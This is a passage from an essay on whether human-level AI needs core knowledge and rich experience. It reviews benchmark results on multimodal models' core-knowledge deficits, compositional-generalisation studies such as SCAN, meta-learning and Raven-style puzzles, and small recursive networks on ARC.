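The best-known reply to this way of thinking is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know about the problem, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a rival method overtakes theirs by using much more computation for search and learning. In the 1970s, for example, speech researchers programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that used much less of this knowledge.

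Sutton explicitly applies his argument to the subject matter of core knowledge, telling researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He thinks the world is too complex for such shortcuts, and that designers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover that complexity. In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, Luo, Li and Deng quote this passage and object that past success is a poor guide to the future if nobody can explain it. They have a point, since a trend across four fields cannot show that a fifth will follow.

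Sutton and Marcus disagree more about how to classify the facts than about the facts themselves. Sutton counts tree search in Go as a victory for general methods, while Marcus counts it as innate machinery. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution.

Buckner observes that empiricist philosophers such as Locke and Hume denied that the mind starts with ideas, but took for granted that it has general faculties such as memory and imagination. He argues that the two sides today disagree about how many special-purpose concepts and learning systems a mind needs at the start. A special-purpose mechanism might react only to flies, and only by flicking out the tongue, whereas a general-purpose memory can store anything.

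By this standard, an empiricist can accept tree search as long as it works equally well in many other domains. Convolution is acceptable too, because it helps with any data that has the right mathematical pattern, spatial or not. Buckner is more suspicious of convolutional layers that DeepMind tuned specifically for Go. He concludes that general-purpose biases, combined with experience, may be enough for rational thought, citing the many problems that deep networks have solved after systems with hand-coded knowledge had repeatedly failed.

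Core knowledge doesn't fit neatly into either of Buckner's two categories. He acknowledges that "object" and "number" apply much more widely than "disease" or "kinship", and that one referee might call a position slightly nativist where another would call it mostly empiricist. He groups Mitchell and Chollet with the moderate nativists, though only Chollet recommends building the knowledge in. He proposes that researchers settle the matter by building agents using each approach and comparing them.

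The result of that comparison will bear on the built-in claim but won't refute the mastery claim. Sutton wants machines to discover objects and space for themselves, and Buckner expects networks to extract such concepts from experience, but both could agree with Mitchell about what a human-level machine must end up knowing.

### Complex skills without simple ones

Luo, Li and Deng give the argument that comes closest to supporting Mitchell. They start from two familiar complaints about language models. One is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which is the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa. The other is that a model may solve a difficult problem and then fail when someone changes a minor detail. Luo and his co-authors think that both have the same cause:

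1. In people, complex abilities grow out of simpler ones in the same domain.
2. A complex ability without that basis is brittle, so it fails when details change.
3. Language models have many complex abilities but lack the simple ones.
4. Their complex abilities will therefore remain brittle until they acquire the simple ones.

To illustrate the first premise, they describe a child who at first thinks a row of coins has more coins when it is spread out. Understanding that the number stays the same prepares the child for arithmetic. Similarly, learning to see a scene from another person's position prepares a child to understand other people's intentions.

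These examples come from Piaget, who thought children build their understanding in stages through a general process of adjusting to experience. Spelke developed the idea of core knowledge in opposition to accounts like his. Luo and his co-authors therefore take their list of foundations from Spelke and their picture of development from Piaget. Evidence for Piaget's sequence of abilities isn't automatically evidence that Spelke's systems underlie it, though combining the two theories in this way isn't incoherent.

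The second premise is the most doubtful, because it assumes that a fact about children also holds for machines. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers without knowing anything about rows of coins, and it is not brittle. It shows that a machine can reach the same result dependably by another route, although its skill is narrow and broad skills may be different. Philosophers call abilities that can be produced in different ways multiply realisable, and Luo and his co-authors admit that their argument may fail if robust reasoning is one of them.

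The third premise is a matter for experiment, and its proponents have helped to run one.

### A test of 230 models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested models that accept pictures or video as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, arranged by the stage at which Piaget thought children acquire them. In a question about object permanence, for example, a ball goes under one of several cups, someone shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers asked each question several times with the answers in a different order, to prevent models from scoring well by favouring one position in the list. They tested 230 models with 11 kinds of prompt.

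The results for people and for two OpenAI models, in per cent correct, were as follows.

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | Early | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Continuity of objects | Early | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Object permanence | Early | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Spatial relations | Early | 76 | 68 | 61 |
| Constancy of size, shape and colour | Early | 91 | 81 | 88 |
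| Intuitive physics | Middle | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Taking another's perspective | Middle | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Conservation of quantity | Middle | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Categories and subcategories | Middle | 72 | 58 | 75 |
| Understanding intentions | Late | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Late | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Tool use | Late | 92 | 97 | 98 |

People scored 87 per cent overall, compared with 75 per cent for o1, which had the highest average of the models listed in the paper. People did well at every stage, but the models tended to do better on the later abilities than on the earlier ones. Li and colleagues call this a core knowledge deficit.

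The label depends on their choice of stages. They class understanding intentions, on which both OpenAI models outscored people, as a late ability, but Spelke counts a grasp of goals among the core systems. GPT-4o also matched people at telling objects apart. The largest gap was in perspective-taking, which the researchers themselves say normally develops between the ages of three and six. That is too late for core knowledge in Spelke's sense. Object permanence is the clearest example of a core ability the models lacked, but one open model, InternVL3-78B, still reached 74 per cent on it.

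As models got bigger, performance on seven of the nine early and middle abilities improved significantly less than on the late ones, and perspective-taking got worse. Models trained to reason at length before answering had no clear advantage on 10 of the 12 abilities. Giving models a short description of the concept being tested raised average accuracy by more than 6 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the description may prompt a model to retrieve knowledge that it has but doesn't normally use. If so, part of the deficit lies in applying that knowledge.

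Another result complicates the argument from brittleness. Models that did well on permanence, continuity and spatial relations were not especially good at most of the later abilities. Li and colleagues infer that the later abilities lack their proper foundation. One could equally infer that the models acquired them without building on the earlier ones. The two readings differ only over whether the later abilities are genuine, so the researchers needed a way to tell understanding from imitation.

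### A bridge that really does get narrower

The researchers called their method concept hacking. They took a question that a model might answer from habit and altered the picture to reverse the right answer. In one example, a bridge of constant width stretches out to sea and looks narrower in the distance. A model should answer no when asked whether the bridge itself gets narrower. The researchers then edited the picture so that the bridge did taper, kept the viewpoint and surroundings the same, and repeated the question.

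A model that understands perspective and uses the picture should get both right. A model that has only learned what people usually say about receding bridges will get the first right and the second wrong. If a model gets the first wrong, the researchers conclude that it lacks the concept, even if it gets the second right, because a model that treats distant things as actually smaller would give the same answers.

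Li and colleagues made 45 such pairs. Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. Some, including GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, did well on the ordinary pictures but worse than chance on the altered ones. When shown a bridge that really tapered, GPT-4o said the converging lines created an illusion. Other models had the reverse pattern. People did equally well on both versions, but almost no models did, and larger models came no closer.

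This is the best evidence in the study that a model can score highly without understanding, although 45 pairs are few for such a general conclusion. It is less clear what GPT-4o lacked. It could state the principle that things look smaller when they are further away, but it applied this without checking the picture. The model might have the concept but have failed in perception or attention.

Li and colleagues also answer the objection that a machine might reach general intelligence without human-like core knowledge. They suggest that core knowledge may reflect principles that any intelligent agent has to learn, since other animals have some of it too. If so, even a machine that developed very differently from humans would eventually acquire it. This conjecture is reasonable, but if a human-level machine would acquire core knowledge anyway, its designers would have no particular reason to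 supply it first.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are much better at easy questions.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests 18 recent models on questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, all at Google, first wrote questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They wrote close variants of each, for example by changing names or rearranging the picture. They gave each original question to four people, and kept it and its variants only if at least three solved it. After further checks, the final test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants.

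The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74 per cent. Yet nearly every model could solve at least one question in almost every family at least once.

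Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted the objects in it. More reasoning helped little on visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55 to 98 per cent, but on visual questions it rose only from 67 to 70 per cent.

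These errors don't show that newer models have the same core knowledge deficit. Kelly and colleagues were not testing core knowledge, and only four of their 136 families belong to the category that covers basic physics and object permanence. Exact counting isn't core knowledge either. A model that gets an arrow's direction wrong may still represent hidden objects as continuing to exist, just as a newborn's failures may come from immature vision rather than a lack of core knowledge.

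The pattern of errors also suggests that the models weren't missing whole concepts. Failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the other three, whereas a model with no idea of what "behind" means should fail all four versions of a question about it. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four versions, it usually failed only one. However, 8 per cent of wrong answers resemble the bridge case, in that the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked the changed detail.

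People would not necessarily do better. The human volunteers got 91 per cent right on a single try at the original questions, which is less than the best models scored on the full set. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed and most volunteers had passed. Nobody measured people's consistency. If mistakes were independent, someone who is right 91 per cent of the time would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, so the true figure may be much higher.

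### Three meanings of "human-level"

In the same month that Kelly and colleagues published these results, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Kelly and colleagues mention the proof in their introduction as a contrast to the easy tasks that models still get wrong.

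If "human-level" means matching the best that people have achieved in some demanding field, then the mastery claim is false. Claude helped to settle a question that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, while the strongest public version of Claude still couldn't be relied on to count things in a picture. (Alpöge may have used a different version.)

A defender of the claim might reply that Claude learned from text written by people who have core knowledge, and may have absorbed whatever part of it mathematics requires. That is possible, and Claude clearly has some such knowledge. The proof therefore doesn't show that a machine with no grasp of objects or number could do mathematics, but it does show that a machine can reach the top of a field without first becoming dependable at simple things, which is what "master" would normally mean. AlphaZero is a cleaner but much narrower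 example. It learned nothing from human writing and has no notion of hidden objects or other people's goals, yet it plays chess better than any human.

"Human-level" could instead mean breadth, the ability to do nearly everything people can do. The claim is then true almost by definition. People find things that have rolled under the sofa, judge whether a stack of plates will fall, and see what someone is reaching for, so a machine that couldn't do these things would lack part of the human range. It would also have to be able to tell a joke, but that doesn't make joke-telling the foundation of intelligence. Breadth also requires only that a machine has an ability, regardless of how the ability works or where it came from. A machine that could follow fifty moving objects at once would meet the requirement for tracking objects, although its system for doing so would be quite unlike an infant's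 and it might have learned the skill from video.

Mitchell probably means something more demanding than either of these. She complains about networks that excel at one kind of puzzle but can't transfer the skill, and Luo, Li and Deng worry about models that fail when a detail changes. Both concerns are about reliability, so the claim would then be that no machine can be as dependable as a person in ordinary situations unless it has mastered core knowledge. This version is neither true by definition nor refuted by a mathematical proof.

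It is also unproven. The altered bridge supports it, since a model that relies on familiar patterns will fail when the world departs from them. The errors in the newer test give it less support, because most of them seem to come from poor visual perception and occasional slips. Models are also quickly becoming more reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 answered whole families consistently 50 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Kelly and colleagues did not examine what had changed in training, so the improvement could reflect a better understanding of objects and space, or just better visual perception.

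## Why might richer experience be required?

Testing a finished model can show what it lacks, but not what kind of training would have supplied it. Finding that out requires training the same system in different environments and comparing the results, as Hill and colleagues did on a small scale.

They studied systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and argued that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. Systematic generalisation is only part of abstraction, which also includes finding a rule and sometimes bending it, as people do when they answer **wyz**. But a system that cannot apply a known rule to a new case will struggle to do either.

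### An agent in a simulated room

The agent was deliberately simple, and none of its components had a built-in notion of objects or verbs, or of how words combine. At each moment it received an image of what was in front of it and an instruction such as "lift a pencil". A convolutional network processed the image, and a recurrent network processed the instruction one word at a time. A second recurrent network combined the two results and carried information from one moment to the next. From this network's state, the agent computed a probability for each possible action and an estimate of future reward. Reinforcement learning then made actions more likely if they had led to more reward than expected.

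The room has simulated physics, and the agent sees it from a first-person view. The agent can choose from 26 actions for moving, looking around, and gripping and turning things. Even a simple instruction such as "find a toothbrush" takes about 20 actions to carry out.

In the lifting test, the room contained two objects, and the agent earned a reward for finding or lifting the one named. During training it learned to find and lift about 30 household objects. It also learned to find a dozen others, mostly vehicles such as a helicopter and a bus, but was never told to lift them. When Hill and colleagues then told it to lift these, it succeeded almost every time.

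The putting test was harder. The agent learned to lift about 30 small objects and to put about 20 of them on a bed or a tray. It then had to put the remaining ten there, which meant carrying each object across the room, avoiding the headboard and letting go at the right place. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

Hill and colleagues caution that lifting in the simulation hardly depends on an object's shape, so the movements that lift a mug will also lift a helicopter. A real hand would have to grip the two differently, so the agent's general notion of lifting was easier to acquire than a child's.

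### Learning what "not" means

Negation is a better test of abstraction, and Carey doubts that core knowledge includes any symbol for it. Hill and colleagues trained the agent on instructions such as "find a box" and "find something that is not a box". They used negated instructions for only some objects, then tested the agent on negated instructions for others. The room again held two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

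After learning to negate 6 objects, the agent was right 40 per cent of the time on held-out objects. This is worse than guessing, because an agent told to find something other than a teddy tended to go to the teddy. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects, which would not help with teddies. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent with 40 training objects and 78 per cent with 100. Presumably, as the number of objects grows, one general rule becomes easier to learn than a separate list for each object.

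An agent that gets more than a fifth of new cases wrong still hasn't mastered "not". But the improvement is large, and realism cannot explain it, because all these agents trained in the same kind of room. They differed in how many objects they had learned to negate, and grid puzzles could provide that kind of variety too.

### The same task in a room and on a grid

To find out whether the surroundings mattered, Hill and colleagues trained the same kind of agent in a flat grid world. It saw the whole world from above, picked up an object by moving onto its square, and put it on the bed by moving to the bed's square. In both worlds the agent learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on the bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there.

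They also used an easier colour-and-shape task, in which the agent had to find, for example, a red hat after seeing other red things and other hats. Each result in the table is an average over five agents that started from different random settings.

| Task | Surroundings | Training accuracy (%) | Accuracy on new combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Grid world | 99 | 91 |
| Colour and shape | 3D room | 98 | 97 |
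| Putting | Grid world, fixed view | 99 | 40 |
| Putting | Grid world, view centred on the agent | 93 | 60 |
| Putting | 3D room | 99 | 63 |
| Colour and shape | Still image | 95 | 80 |
| Colour and shape | Agent moving in a 3D room | 100 | 100 |

The difference between the first two rows isn't statistically significant and could be chance, since each had only five agents. The difference between the room and the ordinary grid on the putting task is significant.

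Most of that difference came from the agent-centred view. Hill and colleagues made the grid scroll as the agent moved, so that the agent stayed in the middle and saw only the squares around it. Training became harder, but accuracy on new combinations rose from 40 to 60 per cent.

The benefit came from the agent's fixed position in the picture, rather than from the restricted view forcing it to remember what it could no longer see. In a test that kept the agent in the middle but widened the view to the whole room, accuracy was 64 per cent.

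The centred view might help because what the agent learns with one object transfers more easily to the next. In the fixed view, a carried object can appear on any of 81 squares, and the agent has to learn that carrying a comb in one corner is the same activity as carrying it in another. In the centred view, the object is always in the middle, and the bed's position in the picture gives the direction to walk.

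The last two rows of the table instead compare an agent that could move with one that could not. Hill and colleagues turned the agent into a classifier that looked at one still picture of two objects and chose left or right. An otherwise identical agent could walk up to the objects, so it saw them from many distances and angles. Hill and colleagues liken this to data augmentation, the practice of cropping, flipping or shifting training pictures so that a network learns which differences to ignore. An agent that walks around gets such variations without anyone having to make them.

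### Richness or a few useful properties?

Centring the view closed 20 percentage points of the 23-point gap between the grid and the room, but did not make the grid more natural. The grid still consisted of flat shapes on squares, and in the scrolling version the agent saw less of its world at any moment. Centring helped by removing variation irrelevant to the task, whereas walking around an object adds variation. The term "richness" covers both, so it is too vague to describe what helped.

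The number of objects in training may matter more than either. In the 3D room, the agent scored above 90 per cent after learning to put about 20 objects, but only 63 per cent after learning to put three. The two tests differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

The comparison between the still image and the moving agent also doesn't isolate the effect of training. The moving agent had more views during the test as well as during training, and it could move closer if an object was hard to make out. Its perfect score might therefore reflect better information when it chose. A fairer test would train one network on single views and another on many, then show both a single picture.

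Hill and colleagues tested whether language was responsible, since regular instructions might have taught the agent how to divide up its world. In a simple grid task, agents had to collect all the objects of one kind. Some were told which kind, while others had to try an object and see whether it brought a reward. The agents without language did somewhat worse on both familiar and new combinations, but the gap became negligible with more training. Hill and colleagues call this result inconclusive, and it shows only that language wasn't essential for this one task.

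Later work on images also suggests that particular kinds of variety matter. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that networks learned to recognise new combinations of features when trained on a wider range of combinations, but not when trained on more pictures of the same ones. Making networks larger does not seem to help on its own either. In *COGITAO* (2025), a study of grid puzzles, networks with 25 million parameters handled new combinations no better than networks with one million.

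Hill and colleagues have a more general reason for distrusting simple settings, which they take from *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that we can't work out how huge numbers of particles will behave from the laws that govern single ones, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. By analogy, a neural network might generalise in a rich world in ways we couldn't predict from its behaviour in a simple one.

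The analogy shows that this is possible, but we still need an actual case. Mitchell can reply that physicists, too, begin by isolating phenomena. The comparison of the room with the grid isn't a very good example of what Anderson had in mind. An emergent property would presumably depend on many features of a rich world acting together, but Hill and colleagues traced most of the difference to one feature and reproduced it on a grid.

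### Why networks couldn't "jump twice"

Hill and colleagues wanted to explain failures reported mainly in work such as *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). Brenden Lake, who also helped develop the argument about start-up software, and the linguist Marco Baroni devised SCAN, a miniature language with 13 words and 20,910 commands. Each command translates into one sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes two jumps in a row. The networks only translated symbols into other symbols, without seeing a room or seeking a reward.

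When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands from training, the best network translated 99.8 per cent of them correctly. In a more systematic test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. The best network then got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right, whereas a person who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns "jump" will understand "jump twice" at once.

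Lake and Baroni ran the same test with "turn left", and the best network scored 90 per cent. They attribute the difference to the fact that the action of turning left also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had learned how it fits into longer sequences. Jumping had never occurred alongside anything else. When training included 8 longer commands with "jump", accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88 per cent.

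As with negation, generalisation improved gradually as the network was trained on more varied examples. This also makes the contrast between SCAN and the simulated room less striking. Before the test, Hill and colleagues' agent had searched for or lifted every object in many different scenes, whereas SCAN's networks had been trained on "jump" in a single context. The agent's advantage may have come partly from more varied experience of the parts it had to combine, and not only from having a body and a view.

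*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation, but similar failures occurred elsewhere. One example is COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) recounts that transformers, the kind of network used in language models, scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence in COGS but only 16 to 35 per cent on new kinds.

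### Practising on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might discover general rules if it had to learn in many related environments. Six years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they applied the idea by training a small transformer on 100,000 artificial languages, each with its own randomly generated rules.

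In one such language, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles. The network receives up to 14 examples like these and has to interpret new phrases, such as "wif fep", which means three green circles. In the next language, "fep" may mean something else, so the network can do well only by working out the meanings from the examples, rather than memorising them. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. After training, the network's weights are fixed, so it can use only the examples to interpret each new language.

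Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly. The network averaged 82 per cent when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, and the best version was always right when it gave its most probable answer. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training, so the network's resemblance to people is partly a result of that choice. They also adapted the method to SCAN's "jump" test, where the error rate fell from 99 to 0.2 per cent.

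This is the strongest evidence against the idea that systematic generalisation comes only from rich experience. The network was trained on tasks in which the parts kept changing, and it had to work out afresh how to combine them. It had never seen a picture, moved through a room or read an ordinary sentence, and it had no special machinery for symbols.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to coloured grids. In its puzzles, for example, L-shaped objects move down, green objects flip over, and objects near a grey marker grow. The examples show each change alone and in pairs, and the solver has to apply all three at once. A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained only on such puzzles, answered 78 per cent correctly in the main test and averaged 87 per cent over four versions of it. GPT-4o and two other general-purpose language models of the time scored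 below 3 per cent.

The network relied heavily on examples that combined two changes. When Mondorf and colleagues removed them, its average score fell from 87 to 21 per cent. So it was far better at extending a combination by one step than at building one from separate parts.

### Where the practice stops helping

Lake and Baroni reported that their network failed every SCAN command that required a longer sequence than it had practised, and every COGS sentence with a new and more complex structure. They concluded that the method works when a new task as a whole resembles the training tasks, even if its phrases are new.

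Later work found failures on phrases much closer to the original test. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They kept the language and examples of the original test but generated 100 new phrases, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The assignment should make no difference to a system that has learned the rules. The network was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25, and on the other 24 its success depended on the assignment.

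The network could also learn a word meaning "repeat this *n* times" if *n* was between 2 and 8, the range it had practised, but not if *n* was 1 or 9. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any rules of length four. It couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practised shorter and longer rules. They expect that people would fill the gap easily, but they didn't test this.

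*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the original scores were so high. Willkomm and colleagues retrained the transformer, which scored 95 per cent on the standard test, but 178 of the 200 test languages used sets of rule types that had also occurred together in training. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent on two-word phrases to 65 per cent on eight-word phrases, which were still within the training range, and to 16 per cent on nine-word phrases. The network could also answer both halves of a two-rule problem correctly and still fail to combine them. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it recombines familiar patterns and has not abstracted the rules.

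Networks trained without this method show a similar weakness on other puzzles. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained transformers on 30 million problems in which the solver turns one board of digits into another by shifting rows and columns or rotating small blocks. The largest network solved 80 per cent of new problems generated in the same way. It solved 55 per cent of problems chosen so that moves partly cancel or hide one another's effects, and only 16 per cent of the hardest of these.

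This evidence counts against the claim that practice on idealised tasks is enough for general abstraction, at least with the networks and training routines tried so far. It doesn't show that rich experience would do better, because nobody in these studies trained the same networks on it. The only available comparison is GPT-4, which had learned from a vast amount of human writing and scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023. GPT-4 is much older than today's models, but its score shows that varied natural input does not guarantee systematic generalisation.

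### What counts as experience?

Several theories that are older and broader than these experiments also support the case for rich experience, but they differ on what the experience has to contain.

In his theory of grounded cognition, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposes that people think about things by partly re-creating the experience of perceiving and using them. Thinking about a hammer means reactivating some of the brain states involved in seeing one, feeling its weight and swinging it. On this theory, forming a concept requires sensory and bodily experience, including feelings and other inner states, and a system that has only processed symbols lacks that experience. Critics reply that these brain states might accompany thought without being part of it.

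The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson developed a related theory that is directly about abstraction. They argue that people understand abstract matters through metaphors drawn from physical experience. Prices "rise" because adding things to a pile makes it higher, and an argument can have a "foundation" because buildings do. Mitchell's bridge loan fits this account well. On their account, abstraction requires the experience of living in a body among things one can stack, enter, push and fall off.

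Language models pose a problem for both theories because they use such metaphors fluently without having bodies. Barsalou and Lakoff could reply that the models learned the metaphors from writers who had bodies. But if a machine can acquire enough of bodily experience from text, it doesn't need its own body, and the theories then describe how people acquired their concepts more than what a machine needs.

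Yann LeCun, who denied in his debate with Marcus that any particular knowledge had to be innate, thinks text gives machines too little to learn from. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. He wants machines to learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what happens next, rather than every pixel. A machine could learn a lot by watching, but it would also need to learn what its own actions do before it could plan.

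His comparison of quantities is weaker than it first appears. Much of what the eye sees changes little from one moment to the next, so the number of bytes it receives is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. The stronger part of his argument is that people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as how a towel hangs when dropped over a chair.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines experience in terms of action, as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act on the world through more than conversation, and pursue rewards based on the results of their actions rather than on a human's judgement of those actions. For instance, an agent that gives health advice might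 learn from its user's sleep and heart rate.

They argue that a system trained to imitate people will also inherit their mistakes. If such a system had learned from the thinkers of 5,000 years ago, it might explain physical events by spirits, and it could discover the error only by making predictions and checking them against the world. This argument is about going beyond human knowledge rather than learning to abstract as people do, but the two goals are connected, because an agent that tests a rule on new cases can discover that the rule is wrong. Sutton's lecture slides express the underlying idea as "to know is to predict experience". On this view, knowing that a ball is behind the sofa is partly expecting to see it if you walk round to look.

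Experience in this sense doesn't have to be natural or full of sensory detail. One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks each step. AlphaProof's world consisted entirely of formal statements, which makes it as idealised as any letter-string puzzle. But AlphaProof could act in that world, whereas a machine learning from LeCun's video would only watch.

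Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier programs that learned by acting, such as AlphaZero, never moved from closed problems with one exact goal to the open-ended problems of the real world. They think human-written text gave language models the breadth those programs lacked, and that agents acting in the real world can now combine that breadth with their own discoveries. They offer this as a forecast, without an experiment that separates the effect of acting from the effect of the text.

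## How far does training on idealised puzzles alone go?

Researchers can test whether puzzles alone can teach abstraction by training a network only on puzzles and seeing which new ones it solves. Barrett, Felix Hill and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, the year before Hill and his colleagues published their work on the simulated room. Barrett's team created the 1.2 million Raven-style problems that Mitchell's review describes. They tested their best network on problems that differed from its training problems in known ways, and its scores ranged from 64 per cent down to chance.

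### Raven-style problems with a piece missing

A program built each problem from one to four rules, each consisting of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means that the shade of the shapes changes steadily along the rows or columns. Barrett and colleagues could therefore leave a chosen piece out of training and test the network on problems that needed it. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

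| Left out of training | Accuracy on problems like those in training (%) | Accuracy on problems that need the missing piece (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Every other shade and size | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Some pairings of familiar rules | 63.9 | 41.9 |
| Some pairings of familiar attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Some rules | 63.4 | 19.0 |
| The upper half of the range of shades and sizes | 69.3 | 17.2 |
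| All rules about the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 |
| All rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so small differences between rows mean little. The network could handle shades and sizes between those it had practised, and it had some success with new pairings of familiar rules. But it could not apply a relation to a new attribute. After practising rules about the shade of lines and the size of shapes, it did about as well as guessing on rules about the shade of shapes. Barrett and colleagues expect people would manage this easily, though they didn't test them. The network may have failed on the upper half of the range simply because it didn't perceive shades and sizes it had never seen in training.

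In another version, the network also had to name the relations, objects and attributes in each training problem. Accuracy rose from 62.6 to 76.9 per cent when nothing was missing from the training problems, and from 27.2 to 51.7 per cent on new pairings of attributes, but accuracy on the colour of shapes stayed close to chance. Naming the rules helped the network to recombine what it had practised but not to extend it. The network also received some of the researchers' analysis of the problems through the names, so it was not trained on puzzles alone.

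Barrett and colleagues observe that people bring everyday knowledge to such tests, whereas the network was trained on only a few relations, repeated across a vast number of examples. This is close to the view that Hill later defended. But the study did not test a network with richer experience for comparison, so it shows where training on these problems failed, not what would have worked better.

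### How a tiny network solves a grid puzzle

ARC puzzles are harder to practise for. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 contest, each puzzle has its own logic. Even so, small networks trained from scratch now solve about half of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. These networks learn only from the puzzles and material generated from them, with no earlier training on language or images.

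Many of these networks descend from the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in October 2025. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, and Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, explain most of the steps:

1. **Encoding.** The software places each grid on a 30-by-30 canvas and turns it into a row of 900 symbols. Ten symbols stand for colours, and two mark the padding and the edge of the grid.
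2. **Labelling.** Each puzzle gets a label, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the network's weights. Every worked example becomes a separate exercise, in which the network receives the left-hand grid and the label and has to produce the right-hand grid. It never sees the examples beside the test grid, so the label has to carry whatever is specific to that puzzle's rule.
3. **Refinement.** The network keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad four times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then updates the draft once. It repeats this cycle three times per round for 16 rounds, so the same two layers run 240 times. During training it receives a correction after every round.
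4. **Voting.** The network answers many rotated and recoloured copies of the test grid. The software reverses these changes and submits the two most common answers, because ARC allows two attempts.

Repeated refinement lets a small network correct its early mistakes, but it may not be essential. The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary transformer that matches TRM without refinement, after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. Its score fell to 24 per cent with either of two changes: removing the puzzle labels, or giving the network each cell's place in a single long row instead of its coordinates. However, Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that a network without refinement scored only 33.5 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent for their best network with it.

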